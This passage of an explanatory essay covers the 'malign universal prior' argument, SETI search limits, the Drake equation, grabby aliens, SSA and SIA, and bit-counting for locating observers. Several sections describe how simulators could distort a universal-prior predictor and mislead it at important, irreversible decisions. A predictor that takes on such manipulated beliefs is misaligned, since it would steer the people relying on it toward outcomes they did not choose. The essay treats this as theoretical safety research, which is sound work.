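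Kosoy also thinks a time penalty is not enough, because a reasoner can take the simulators seriously without running their universe. Her summoned being only estimates what sorts of civilisation exist and what they would want to simulate, which could take much less time. She argues that any powerful reasoner is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations and can work out what simulators would do.

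### What enough data guarantees

The researcher John Wentworth, in a review of Xu's post, argues that this line of reasoning seems to conflict with a theorem. In any world that a program can generate, the universal prior eventually predicts as well as the best possible program. Simulators who keep predicting worse than that program must therefore lose their weight, even if they concentrate on worlds where their own program is short, and with enough data they can no longer distort the prior's predictions.

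Nobody can calculate how much data is enough. The theorem also requires a computable world, and a world that depends on the universal prior's predictions isn't computable. Somebody could copy the predictor, find out what it is about to predict and make the opposite happen every time. Wentworth concludes that simulators are dangerous only when predictions affect what happens. He expects that a better theory of reasoners who are part of the world they predict would remove the problem.

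But if simulators wait for an important decision whose results nobody can check, as the reply to the review suggests, a wrong prediction does them no harm, because no later observation contradicts it. They could also mislead somebody whose decision can't be reversed, even if the mistake soon became obvious.

The theorem allows this because it limits total error. If the program for the world is 500 bits long, the universal prior can lose at most about 500 bits of accuracy over all its predictions. Giving a probability of 1/1,024 to something that then happens uses 10 of those bits, so the limit allows about fifty such mistakes. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes a computable version of the prior that covers only programs below a fixed length and running time, with a similar limit on errors. Another commenter objects that a program could still make its few errors when they matter most.

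### A predictor that is not part of its world

In his 2025 post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth locates the problem in how the universal prior treats the person or machine using it. He had previously thought that if the prior gives weight to simulators, then we should too, and there is no mistake to exploit. He took the argument more seriously after discussions at a conference, especially with the researcher Sam Eisenstat, and came to think that the prior leaves out our knowledge that anything making predictions about our universe is also part of it.

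Simulators gain partly by skipping places such as the inside of a star, where nothing could use the prior to make predictions. Suppose places containing a predictor have a share 2^(−A) of the direct weight, and simulators reproduce only those places. If we built the same restriction into the prior, the weight of each remaining direct explanation would also rise by a factor of 2^A. The simulators would lose this advantage and be S + R bits behind, just as if they had reproduced everything.

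This calculation goes further than Wyeth's post, and it depends on changing the prior. Even if your observations make it obvious that you are a predictor, this doesn't reduce the simulators' advantage under the original prior, because their records contain the same observations. Under the new prior, simulators could still gain by choosing predictors who face important decisions or use a convenient machine, unless that prior also took those facts into account. Kosoy similarly thinks that a reliable solution requires hypotheses about the whole world, including the reasoner, instead of hypotheses about the reasoner's observations.

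Wyeth also argues that simulators who intervene should be given less weight over time. They might change a simulation just after each important moment, and he supposes that such moments have short descriptions. There are fewer than 2^(n + 1) descriptions of n bits or fewer, so moments with short descriptions must eventually become rare. Someone who has lived through many such moments without seeing an intervention should conclude that they are probably not in that kind of simulation. But description lengths grow very slowly over time, so it could take many years to become confident of this.

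In the comment that Wyeth quotes, Dai suggests how simulators might avoid this loss. After intervening in a simulation, they could stop it and use the same computers to start another from a history without interventions. They would then always have new simulations that match everything you have observed, however long you have gone without seeing anything unusual.

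## What can be inferred from seeing no aliens

A pointer that locates you by listing civilisations needs fewer bits if the universe contains only a few. Nobody knows how many there are. The main evidence is that astronomers have searched for others for more than sixty years and found none.

### The searches so far

*Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026) counts more than 200 searches since 1960, none of which has led to a confirmed detection. Most looked for artificial radio signals, and others for optical or infrared signs of technology.

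A search that finds nothing sets an upper limit on how common detectable transmitters are. If a fraction f of stars had a transmitter that the search could detect, the chance of finding none at n stars would be (1 − f)^n, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. After checking 1,000 stars and finding none, astronomers can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about three stars in 1,000 have such a transmitter. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches with the Green Bank Telescope* (Margot 2026) reports a limit of 6.3 × 10^(−5), or one star in 16,000, for stars within 20,000 light years of the Sun. This limit applies only to transmitters that are strong enough to detect and always point at Earth. If they point at Earth 1% of the time, the limit is a hundred times higher.

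Other recent searches have similar gaps. *The FAST-SETI Milky Way Globular Cluster Survey I* (2025) covered several hundred thousand stars in five dense star clusters, but could only detect a transmitter there if it broadcast about 10^16 watts in all directions. That is hundreds of times the power humanity uses, though a beam aimed at us would need much less. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) improves the limits on distant transmitters by counting the background stars in a telescope's view. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) found no signal from an interstellar comet.

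Astronomers have also looked for civilisations that use the energy of a whole galaxy. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites the Ĝ infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies, which found none where a civilisation uses more than 85% of the starlight.

### Undetected, absent from the galaxy, or absent from the observable universe

We have detected no aliens. We would need further evidence to conclude, as people often do, that there are none in our galaxy, or even in the observable universe.

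Our galaxy has at least 10^11 stars. If Margot's limit held for all of them, it would still allow about six million transmitters constantly pointed at Earth. A civilisation like ours would be much harder to notice. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that equipment like ours could detect humanity's typical radio emissions from about 60 light years away, and the galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across.

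The lack of visitors is stronger evidence. Most estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age. If a civilisation had started long ago, it should have reached us by now. But this is evidence only against civilisations that settle other stars and leave signs we would recognise.

An empty galaxy would tell us little about whether intelligent life exists elsewhere in the observable universe. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016) estimates that the observable universe has about 10^21 rocky planets. If intelligent life arises on one planet in 10^15, the observable universe would have about a million civilisations, but a galaxy with 10^11 planets would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing any.

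### Uncertainty in the Drake equation

The Drake equation estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, by multiplying seven factors:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of those that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation remains detectable.

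People usually choose one value for each factor in the Drake equation and multiply them to get N, the expected number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy. Of the published estimates that Sandberg and colleagues collected, 64% put N above 100. If N were that high, an empty galaxy would be extraordinarily improbable, so the silence would be a paradox. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the paradox comes from treating guesses as certain.

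The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors to get the probability that a star has a civilisation. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so its average is 0.1. Multiplying the averages gives one star in a billion, or 100 civilisations among the galaxy's 100 billion stars, and the chance that the galaxy has none is then about 4 × 10^(−44). But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

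For the real equation, they consider the origin of life the most uncertain factor by far. They give the rate at which life begins on a habitable planet a median of once per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. The resulting average for N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. They then update on several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Alone in our galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
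|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in the Ĝ survey | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The fourth row assumes a 50% chance that galaxy-wide civilisations are possible and, if they are, a 1% chance that any given civilisation becomes one. Radio searches barely change the probabilities. Nearly all the evidence from seeing no aliens comes from the last row, which requires that civilisations can settle the galaxy and that we would notice if they had.

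The high starting probabilities depend on the huge uncertainty about how life begins. The other factors matter much less. Even with the most optimistic published value for each of them, there is a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. The discovery of an easy chemical route from ordinary molecules to life could lower these probabilities a great deal.

### A prior for very small probabilities

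Tegmark suggested giving equal weight to each power of ten when estimating the probability of intelligent life on a planet. Any probability below about 10^(−21) would probably leave us alone in the observable universe. Far more powers of ten lie below that point than above it, so he concluded that we are probably alone.

Lacki objects that this prior needs a lower limit. A limit based on the number of possible configurations of the observable universe would be around 10^(−10^122), but the prior probability of aliens in the observable universe would then be only about 10^(−121). Someone with this prior would sooner believe they were hallucinating than accept any evidence of aliens.

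He instead considers how many conditions intelligent life requires. If there are N independent conditions (a different N from Drake's), each with a probability of 1/2, the probability of life is 2^(−N). We don't know whether N is closer to ten, a thousand or a million, so he spreads the weight roughly evenly over the powers of ten of N. More exactly, for a probability p, his "log log" prior is uniform in

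ln(1 − ln p).

This quantity is 0 when p is 1, and about 3.9 when p is 10^(−21). If the lowest possible p is 10^(−10^9), roughly the chance of assembling one particular genome of 1.7 billion letters at random, the quantity reaches 21.6. The values for which we would expect aliens in the observable universe then make up 3.9/21.6, or 18%, of the full range. This matches Lacki's main estimate of the probability that such aliens exist. Under other assumptions, his estimate ranges from 1.4% to 47%.

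Sandberg and colleagues' prior puts the same probability at 62%. Both priors are reasonable attempts to express ignorance about the origin of life, so we shouldn't rely much on either figure.

### Why an empty sky is weaker evidence than it looks

These calculations leave out how a civilisation's expansion would affect who is left to look at the sky. Suppose a civilisation nine billion light years away starts to expand at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, light from the start of its expansion reaches us after nine billion years, and the civilisation arrives a billion years later. If it takes over the places it reaches and prevents new civilisations from arising there, people on Earth can see it coming only during that billion years, because there would be no independent civilisation here afterwards.

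The faster civilisations expand, the less likely we are to see one that hasn't yet reached us. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) calculates the size of this effect. If civilisations expand at a fraction v of the speed of light, then a fraction v³ of those that began early enough and close enough for their light to have reached us should already have arrived. That fraction is 12.5% at 50% of the speed of light, 73% at 90% and 97% at 99%.

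Let m be the average number of expanding civilisations whose light would have reached a place like ours by now. The probability that a place is unoccupied and has an empty sky is e^(−m), or 5% if m is 3. But the probability that a place is unoccupied is e^(−mv³), so the share of unoccupied places with an empty sky is

e^(−m) / e^(−mv³) = e^(−m(1 − v³)).

If m is 3 and v is 0.9, this comes to 44%. Someone who ignored the selection effect would treat the silence as strong evidence against three such civilisations, while someone who reasoned only from the unoccupied places would find it unsurprising.

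This argument applies only to civilisations that expand. It doesn't help explain why we haven't detected civilisations that transmit signals without expanding, since they wouldn't stop us from existing.

### How SSA and SIA read the same silence

The two rules for counting observers differ on whether to ignore the occupied places. Suppose that m is 0.01, 1 or 10, each with a prior probability of one third, and that v³ is 1/2, so civilisations expand at about 79% of the speed of light. Suppose also that the same fraction of civilisations at our stage go on to expand in each case, so that civilisations at our stage would arise in proportion to m if expanding civilisations did not prevent any from arising. We would notice an expanding civilisation if its light had reached us, and we see none.

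If the reference class for SSA is the civilisations now at our stage in unoccupied places, the probability of an empty sky is e^(−m/2). SIA weights each case in proportion to the number of civilisations at our stage with an empty sky, which is m × e^(−m).

| m | SSA weight | Probability under SSA | SIA weight | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 62% | 0.0099 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.607 | 38% | 0.368 | 97% |
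| 10 | 0.007 | 0.4% | 0.0005 | 0.1% |

An m of 10 is very unlikely under both SSA and SIA. Among the remaining values, the silence is slight evidence for the lowest density under SSA. Under SIA, an m of 1 is far more likely than 0.01, because it gives a hundred times as many chances for someone like us to arise and still leaves over a third of places empty.

The difference is larger with a wider prior. Olson gives equal prior weight to each power of ten, as Tegmark does. Under SIA, if a survey of the whole sky to great distances found no expanding civilisations, m would have an average of 1 and a 95% chance of lying between about 0.025 and 3.7. Extending the prior to much lower densities would hardly change this. Under SSA with the same reference class, finding none would be almost equally likely at all values of m far below 1. If the prior extends down to 10^(−100), nearly all the weight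 stays on values at which we would be alone.

Nobody has yet carried out such a deep survey. Until then, SIA gives a probability of 1 − v³ that at least one expanding civilisation is visible, and an expected number of 1/v³ − 1. If civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the probability is 7/8 and the expected number is seven. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, therefore consider SIA testable.

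They also find that SIA lowers both the estimated maximum speed of expansion and the chance that a civilisation like ours survives to expand, because slower or rarer expansion leaves room for more civilisations in our position. A survey that found nothing would partly reverse these changes, since it would favour faster expansion.

Olson suspects that SIA itself is the weakest part of his argument. The prediction hardly depends on the details of cosmology or on the prior, so almost all the information comes from SIA. The Presumptuous Philosopher case raises the same worry. It is less extreme here because SIA favours only civilisations with our evidence, and so stops favouring higher densities once civilisations would fill the universe.

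### Expanding civilisations and our early date

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, reason from when humans appeared as well as from the fact that we see no aliens. They ask why we appeared only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, when some stars will shine for trillions of years.

The argument begins with Brandon Carter's model, in which evolution must complete several hard steps, each so improbable that it would usually take much longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce advanced life, provided that advanced life remains unlikely even there. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some of them lasting two thousand times as long. If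 their planets are habitable, nearly all advanced life should appear long after us.

Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n, the number of steps. On planets where all the steps happen in time, each step and the habitable time left over have the same average length. Earth should be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total, so each of these periods should average 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. The roughly 1.1 billion years remaining suggest four steps, while life's appearance within about 0.4 billion years suggests twelve. After adjusting for the difference between a planet and a larger region of space, Hanson and colleagues use a middle estimate of six and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.

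They explain our early date with a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they take over and prevent others from arising there. If such civilisations will soon fill the universe, anyone who arises independently has to do so early. The model has three parameters:

- The power n comes from the hard steps.
- The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from treating our date as a random draw from the dates at which they originate. Our date can serve this purpose even if humanity never expands.
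- The speed comes from the empty sky. Slow expansion would leave enormous regions visible to us, so they conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they could meet a grabby civilisation 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

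The speed estimate works only if we could recognise an occupied region. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without making large visible changes, in which case we could infer from an empty-looking sky only that conspicuous civilisations are rare. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility. If the changes are too subtle for us to have noticed, our observations no longer constrain the speed, but we can still use our date if we would know that we were inside an occupied region.

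A later simulation compares the anthropic rules within a similar model, with priors close to those of Sandberg and colleagues. SIA makes it almost certain that many expanding civilisations will exist in the part of the universe that our descendants could influence. If the reference class is observers in civilisations that haven't expanded, SSA gives about an 85% probability that none will exist there.

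Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the same kind of SSA, but the second result differs from theirs because other things besides a deadline could make our date typical. There might be fewer hard steps, or planets around long-lived stars might not support advanced life, and SSA favours those explanations in this simulation. The simulation also reveals a possible inconsistency in the original argument. The argument estimates n from Earth's remaining habitable time, which compares us with observers on planets that last as long as ours. We aren't especially early among those observers, but the puzzle about our date compares us with all advanced life.

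The result under SSA therefore depends heavily on red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that last longest. If we knew that their planets could support advanced life for trillions of years, SSA would favour expanding civilisations after all. Hanson and colleagues argue that life might develop in many ways, including some on ocean worlds that avoid most of the problems of planets near red dwarfs. But nobody has yet observed life on such a planet.

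One can also ask which universe to assume when deciding how to act, without assigning it a probability. In the same simulation, people who want to maximise total welfare should act as if many expanding civilisations will exist, much as under SIA, while those who want to maximise average welfare should usually act as if none will, much as under SSA.

### Why we don't belong to an expanding civilisation

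If grabby civilisations fill the universe, they may eventually contain far more observers than all the planets where life arose independently. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, objects that we should then expect to be members of a grabby civilisation. If such members outnumber observers at our stage by a million to one, and SSA's reference class includes both, our chance of being at this stage is only about one in a million. Our earliness, which the grabby aliens theory was supposed to explain, would again be surprising.

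Hanson and colleagues could reply that their model concerns when civilisations originate, so the comparison should include only civilisations that arose independently. Barta answers that if we can leave out members of grabby civilisations because we know we aren't among them, we can leave out the inhabitants of red-dwarf planets for the same reason, and our early date would then not be puzzling.

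Alternatively, grabby civilisations might contain few or no observers. They might send out machines that aren't conscious, or set off a physical process that destroys everything it reaches. Such a process would still impose a deadline without creating new observers. Barta finds these replies unattractive, since even a very low rate of reproduction could produce a huge population across so much space.

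SIA avoids the objection more easily. Members of grabby civilisations aren't in our situation, so adding them doesn't lower a theory's weight, just as adding the lizards around Tau Ceti didn't. But later civilisations around red dwarfs aren't in our situation either, so someone who uses SIA doesn't need a deadline to explain why we are early. Barta's objection therefore makes our date weaker evidence for expanding civilisations, though it doesn't show that they are absent.

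### A range of densities

We can compare these results by the number of galaxies per expanding civilisation. Hanson and colleagues count about 7 × 10^7 galaxies in a cube one billion parsecs (3.26 billion light years) on each side, most much smaller than the Milky Way. At that density, the observable universe has roughly 10^12 galaxies.

In Olson's model, an m of 1 corresponds to about 0.0008 new expanding civilisations per billion years in a cube one billion light years on each side. The SIA figures below assume, for illustration, that this rate has lasted for five billion years and that a deep survey finds nothing.

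| Basis | Galaxies per expanding civilisation |
|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues, once the universe is full | 10^5 to 3 × 10^7 |
| SIA with Olson's model, so far | about 10^8 to 2 × 10^10 |
| SSA with a prior that extends to very low densities | probably more than 10^12, with no clear upper limit |

Civilisations that never expand could be much more common than grabby ones. Assuming six hard steps, Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect another non-expanding civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 of them for each grabby one. To expect one active now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million, even if each lasted a million years. They consider such ratios discouraging for humanity's future, since hardly any civilisation like ours would go on to expand. SIA favours higher ratios because they put more civilisations in our position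 without filling the universe.

The plausible density of expanding civilisations therefore ranges from about one per 100,000 galaxies to fewer than one in the observable universe, a factor of at least ten million.

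## How the rarity of civilisations changes the cost of locating us

Nobody seems to have published an argument that uses the absence of aliens to work out how many bits it takes to locate an observer, though a few writers have supplied parts of one. In *Re Hanson’s Grabby Aliens*, Lorec suspects that most universes with short programs contain no civilisation, that many contain one and that very few contain two. Lorec therefore isn't surprised that we find only one here, but doesn't discuss pointers.

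In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel discuss pointers but not aliens. They argue that a rule for reading observations from a clump of dust in outer space is about as hard to write as a rule for reading them from a robot, so someone who starts from the universal prior should find it equally plausible that they are the dust or the robot. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* mentions that many universes have no observers, but does not estimate how many bits this is worth. A forum commenter has proposed weighting observers by birth order and tested the idea on several explanations for why we see no signs of aliens.

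The calculations below combine these parts. Except where a source is named, they are rough illustrative arithmetic.

### Converting density into bits

Specifying your location to within one cubic metre of the observable universe takes about 268 bits of coordinates, however rare life is. If life is rare, though, nearly all other coordinates specify empty space.

Eight billion human bodies fill about 6 × 10^8 cubic metres, out of 4 × 10^80. The chance that a random point lies inside one of them is

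6 × 10^8 / (4 × 10^80) = 1.5 × 10^(−72), or about 2^(−239).

If each of the 10^23 stars in the observable universe had a similar population, the chance of hitting somebody would be about 2^(−162).

By contrast, a search that lists civilisations needs fewer bits to locate ours when civilisations are rarer. Choosing ours from a list of N takes log2 N bits, which is 76 bits if there is one civilisation per star and zero if we are alone.

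| Populations like ours in the observable universe | Chance that a random point hits somebody | Bits to choose ours from a list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^(−239) | 0 |
| 10^7 (one per 100,000 galaxies) | 2^(−215) | 23 |
| 10^12 (one per galaxy) | 2^(−199) | 40 |
| 10^23 (one per star) | 2^(−162) | 76 |

Each time the number of civilisations halves, a random point becomes half as likely to hit somebody, and the index becomes one bit shorter.

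If the silence showed that we were alone in the observable universe, we would move from the last row to the first, a difference of 76 bits. If it showed only that each galaxy of 10^11 stars had one civilisation, the difference would be about 37 bits. Radio searches alone support a difference of at most about 14 bits, because their best limit is one star in 16,000.

These figures are relative to a universe with people around every star, which hardly anybody expected. The evidence leaves open densities of expanding civilisations from one per 100,000 galaxies to fewer than one in the observable universe, a range that may be as narrow as about 23 bits. But a civilisation that had filled its galaxy could have far more than eight billion people per star, in which case ruling it out would make a difference of more than 76 bits.

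### What simulators gain from an empty universe

Simulators outweigh the direct explanation if A, the number of bits they gain by reproducing only selected observers, is greater than S + R, the number of bits needed to specify their universe and output rule. If they reproduce everybody in a universe like ours, including any aliens, but skip the empty space, and direct explanations find places by coordinates, then A is 239 bits if we are alone and 162 bits if every star has a population like ours.

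The difference comes from the number of people who share the simulators' weight. If we are alone, their program has to pick your record from eight billion, which takes 33 bits. If every star has a population the size of ours, it has to pick from 8 × 10^32, which takes 109 bits.

Xu's Game of Life example puts S + R at 128 bits. The table compares this with 200 bits, an arbitrary higher figure.

| S + R | Alone | One population per galaxy | One population per star |
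|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | Simulators 111 bits ahead | 71 ahead | 34 ahead |
| 200 bits | Simulators 39 bits ahead | 1 behind | 38 behind |

At 128 bits, the simulators have more weight than the direct explanation however common aliens are. At 200 bits, the result depends on how common they are. If we are alone, the simulators outweigh the direct explanation by a factor of about 5 × 10^11, but if every star has a population, the direct explanation has more weight by a factor of about 3 × 10^11. Xu's other two factors, for important decisions and convenient machines, could add 30 to 40 bits to A in every column, which would nearly close the gap in the most crowded universe.

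Simulators in a crowded universe could try to avoid splitting their weight among many civilisations by reproducing only one. Each member of that civilisation would then get as much weight as we do in an empty universe. But with 10^23 civilisations to choose from, simulators with no particular interest in us would be very unlikely to choose ours. Specifying that they chose ours takes 76 bits, which cancels the 76 bits they save by reproducing only one civilisation.

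Lorec suggests that most simple universes contain nobody. This doesn't change the comparison, even though simulators can skip the empty universes as well as the empty space. Suppose that universes with any life have a thousandth of the total prior weight. Skipping the rest adds 10 bits to A. But simulators can arise only in universes with life, so specifying a universe that contains them takes at least 10 bits. S already includes those bits, which cancel the gain in A.

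The rarity of life within a universe needn't raise S in the same way, because a simple program can run a universe large enough to produce a civilisation somewhere.

### A program that recognises life

All of this assumes that direct explanations have no better method of locating us than coordinates. If a program can pick out living observers by itself using C extra bits, A can't be greater than C.

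Cohen guessed that a program that selects important decisions would take 30 bits. At that length, the simulators are at a disadvantage of 98 bits if S + R is 128, and 170 bits if it is 200, whether civilisations are rare or common. The density of civilisations makes no difference to A unless C is over 162 bits. If C is 200 bits, the rarity of life helps the simulators by 38 bits, and it helps them by the full 76 only if C is at least 239.

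The result therefore depends on the length of a program that recognises life. Nobody has written such a program or carefully estimated its length. In ordinary text, 162 bits is about twenty characters. The program would have to start from particles or quantum fields and identify which arrangements of them are alive, and biologists haven't agreed on a definition of life even in English. So the program could quite plausibly be longer than 162 bits.

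But the program doesn't have to be accurate. If it also lists fires and crystals, the list gets longer and the index needs a few more bits, but this may be fewer bits than the code to exclude them would take.

A program could even do without a test for life. Suppose that it looks for matter about as dense as water, at a temperature where water is liquid, and that the two tests take 40 bits. Suppose also that they leave only a layer three kilometres deep on each of about 10^21 rocky planets. (They would really leave other places too, such as the oceans inside some icy moons.) This layer has a volume of about 1.5 × 10^39 cubic metres. If we are alone, a random point in it hits a person with a chance of 2^(−101). If every one of these planets has a population like ours, the chance is 2^(−31). Adding the 40 bits for the tests gives an upper limit on A:

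| | Alone | Every rocky planet inhabited |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on A | 141 bits | 71 bits |
| If S + R is 128 bits | Simulators up to 13 bits ahead | At least 57 behind |
| If S + R is 200 bits | Simulators at least 59 bits behind | At least 129 behind |

Two crude tests reduce the simulators' gain by about 100 bits. The silence is still worth 70 bits, because the tests can't distinguish an inhabited planet from an empty one. In this example, the silence decides the outcome at 128 bits instead of 200. To make the silence irrelevant, a program would need a short test for something that only inhabited planets have.

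The readout, the rule connecting physics to an observer's experience, may matter more than any of these figures. Kosoy and Appel think it probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. They argue that this could matter even though the universal prior can make up for a thousand bits with about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes, because practical learning methods may need much more data. When the best remaining hypotheses predict nearly the same things, the data that separates them may also arrive slowly. Long before it arrived, an advantage of 111 bits would make a simulation look almost certain.

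Kosoy and Appel's own theory doesn't need a readout. It describes an agent by its program and uses a mathematical operation, the bridge transform, to work out which programs a universe runs. The agent is wherever the universe runs its program. A hypothesis about the universe no longer has to include a pointer, so the rarity of civilisations wouldn't affect the hypothesis's length. But they have to assume that the agent has access to its own source code, which no human has.

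In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy claims only that this ends the simulators' astronomical advantage. An agent could then refuse to act unless the action was acceptable under every hypothesis with a reasonable share of the weight. Christiano doubts this is enough, because the precaution works only if the true hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the simulators'.

### Civilisations rarer than one per observable universe

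The figure of 239 bits is for a universe no larger than the observable one. Under Lacki's prior, intelligent life could be far rarer than one case per observable universe.

Suppose that intelligent life arises on one planet in 10^100. The observable universe has about 10^21 rocky planets, so we should expect one civilisation in every 10^79 volumes of its size. If the universe is large enough to make our existence likely, a random point has about a 2^(−501) chance of landing on somebody, so simulators who skip empty space need about 501 fewer bits to locate us.

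Rare life can also lengthen the coordinates needed to locate us. When life is less probable, a universe has to be larger to be likely to contain any observers, and choosing a cubic metre from 10^79 times the volume takes another 262 bits. The emptiness of the space around us does not itself add to the length of the coordinates.

At Lacki's lower limit, where the probability of life is 10^(−10^9), the coordinates would take about 3.3 billion bits. Lacki based this limit on a genome of 1.7 billion letters, which takes 3.4 billion bits to write out at two bits per letter. Pointing to the one place where the right genome happened to form would therefore take about as much information as writing out the genome. A search for living things would still find us without an index.

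### What each pointer implies about aliens

The choice of pointer also affects how common we should expect aliens to be. Suppose a theory implies that civilisations like ours arise ten times as often. If the pointer uses coordinates, the theory's weight increases tenfold, as under SIA, because copies of you are ten times as dense. Its weight stays the same if the pointer instead searches through civilisations, as under SSA, because the share of civilisations that contain a copy of you doesn't change.

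In the earlier example with three possible densities of expanding civilisations, SIA strongly favoured the middle density, while SSA mildly favoured the lowest. Someone who uses UDASSA should move towards SIA's answer if coordinates are the shorter way to locate us, and towards SSA's if a search is shorter. They can't settle how rare aliens are before calculating the length of the pointer, because that length affects their estimate of the rarity.

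This limits how much simulators can gain from very rare life. If direct explanations use coordinates, a theory on which life is a million times rarer adds 20 bits to A but also loses 20 bits of weight relative to a theory on which life is common. The simulators' own weight doesn't fall in the same way, so it can still be relatively high in a nearly empty universe. But we can't take the emptiness as established and count the bits in their favour without considering how it affects the alternatives.

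### Numbering observers in order of birth

So far, we have assumed that the coordinates refer to the present moment. If the pointer's time is also chosen at random since the Big Bang, it will usually miss human history. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived for an average of 25 years, or 2.5 × 10^12 person-years in total. If there had been eight billion people for all 13.8 billion years, the total would have been about 1.1 × 10^20. Choosing a random time therefore lowers the chance of hitting a person by another 25 bits. For an alien population that had stayed at eight billion for a billion years, the reduction would be only about 4 bits.

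The commenter who weights observers by order of birth avoids coordinates for both space and time. The idea comes from a discussion about discounting future moments by the description length of their date. Imagine a list of all observers since the Big Bang, in the order in which they appeared, and give the nth observer a weight of

2^(−K(n)).

For most values of n, this is roughly proportional to

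1/(n × log2 n × log2 log2 n × ...),

so it falls only slightly faster than 1/n. The logarithms can't be left out. If the weights were exactly 1/n, the first trillion observers would have a total weight of about 28, and the total would keep growing with the population. In another forum discussion, someone used 1/n by mistake and concluded that a theory with a trillion copies of you should get 28 times the weight of a theory with one. Other participants pointed out that a number also has to mark its own end. The extra bits this takes keep the total weight of all ranks from exceeding 1.

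The commenter estimates that your rank among humans is between 60 and 120 billion. If there have been no other civilisations, this is also your rank among all observers, and the probability of a rank in that range is about

1/(log2(60 billion) × log2 36) ≈ 1/200.

The commenter then considers six hypotheses:

| Other civilisations | Fit with what we see | Prospects for our own expansion |
|---|---|---|
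| None so far | Fairly good | No bad news |
| A few, none of which has expanded | Good, if the average civilisation has under a trillion members | Poor, below 1% if a hundred have come before us |
| A few, some of which have expanded out of sight | Poor | Similar |
| Many, none of which has expanded | Mixed | Very poor |
| Many, a few of which have expanded out of sight | Poor | Extremely poor |
| Many, which fill the universe and hide this from us | Worst | Uncertain |

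Hypotheses with expanded civilisations do badly because trillions of trillions of observers would have lived before us, and nearly everybody with a similar birth rank would belong to an expanded civilisation. This is close to Barta's objection to the grabby aliens theory. On the last hypothesis, the commenter thinks we would most likely be in a simulation and the main danger would be somebody switching it off.

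The first hypothesis allows intelligent life to arise many times, with Earth as the first case. If all observers had equal weight, it would be very surprising to belong to the first of many civilisations, but this rule gives early observers more weight. The commenter sees one difficulty with this. Only about 5% of stars have yet to form, so if there were going to be many civilisations, a lot of them should already have appeared.

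The commenter gives the second hypothesis a better fit than the first, but the two estimates measure different things. The figure of 1/200 is for a person's rank among all observers. For the second hypothesis, the commenter considers only a person's rank within their own civilisation, which has a chance of at least 1 in 20 of looking like ours. We can compare them by using the rank among all observers for both. Suppose that a hundred civilisations have existed, each with as many people as have lived on Earth, and that ours is equally likely to be any of them. Ignoring the logarithms, our average weight is

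(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100)/100 ≈ 0.05

times what it would be if we came first. The rule therefore favours our being alone by about 20 to 1, before we consider how probable each hypothesis was to begin with.

The rarity of civilisations shortens the pointer that specifies our rank only if the missing civilisations would have come before us. A million earlier civilisations of our size would add about 20 bits to the pointer, while a million later ones would add nothing.

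The rule also has other problems. A program that numbers observers has to recognise them, so it needs the same unwritten code as a search for life. It also needs a starting point for the list. Lorec objects to treating humans as a natural group, since Neanderthals were similar enough to count too, and once the group is widened it is hard to say where to stop. Some ranks have much shorter descriptions than their neighbours, so observer number 2^36, or 68,719,476,736, might get a million times the weight of the person born next. And in an infinite universe where life can arise at random, infinitely many observers will probably have lived before any of us, in which case none of us would have a rank.

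### The doomsday argument

The commenter proposed the rule mainly to avoid a strong form of the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie set out in 1996 and credited to Brandon Carter. Suppose that you are about the 60 billionth human, and that there will be 200 billion people in total under one theory and 200 trillion under another. If you reason as a random member of this group, as SSA recommends with humans as the reference class, your exact birth rank has a probability of 1 in 200 billion under the first theory and 1 in 200 trillion under the second, so it favours the smaller total by a thousand to one.

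Nick Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* derives a similar conclusion from SSA, a reference class of all observers, and a few empirical assumptions that look quite weak. If the argument works, people have systematically overestimated how long our species will last.

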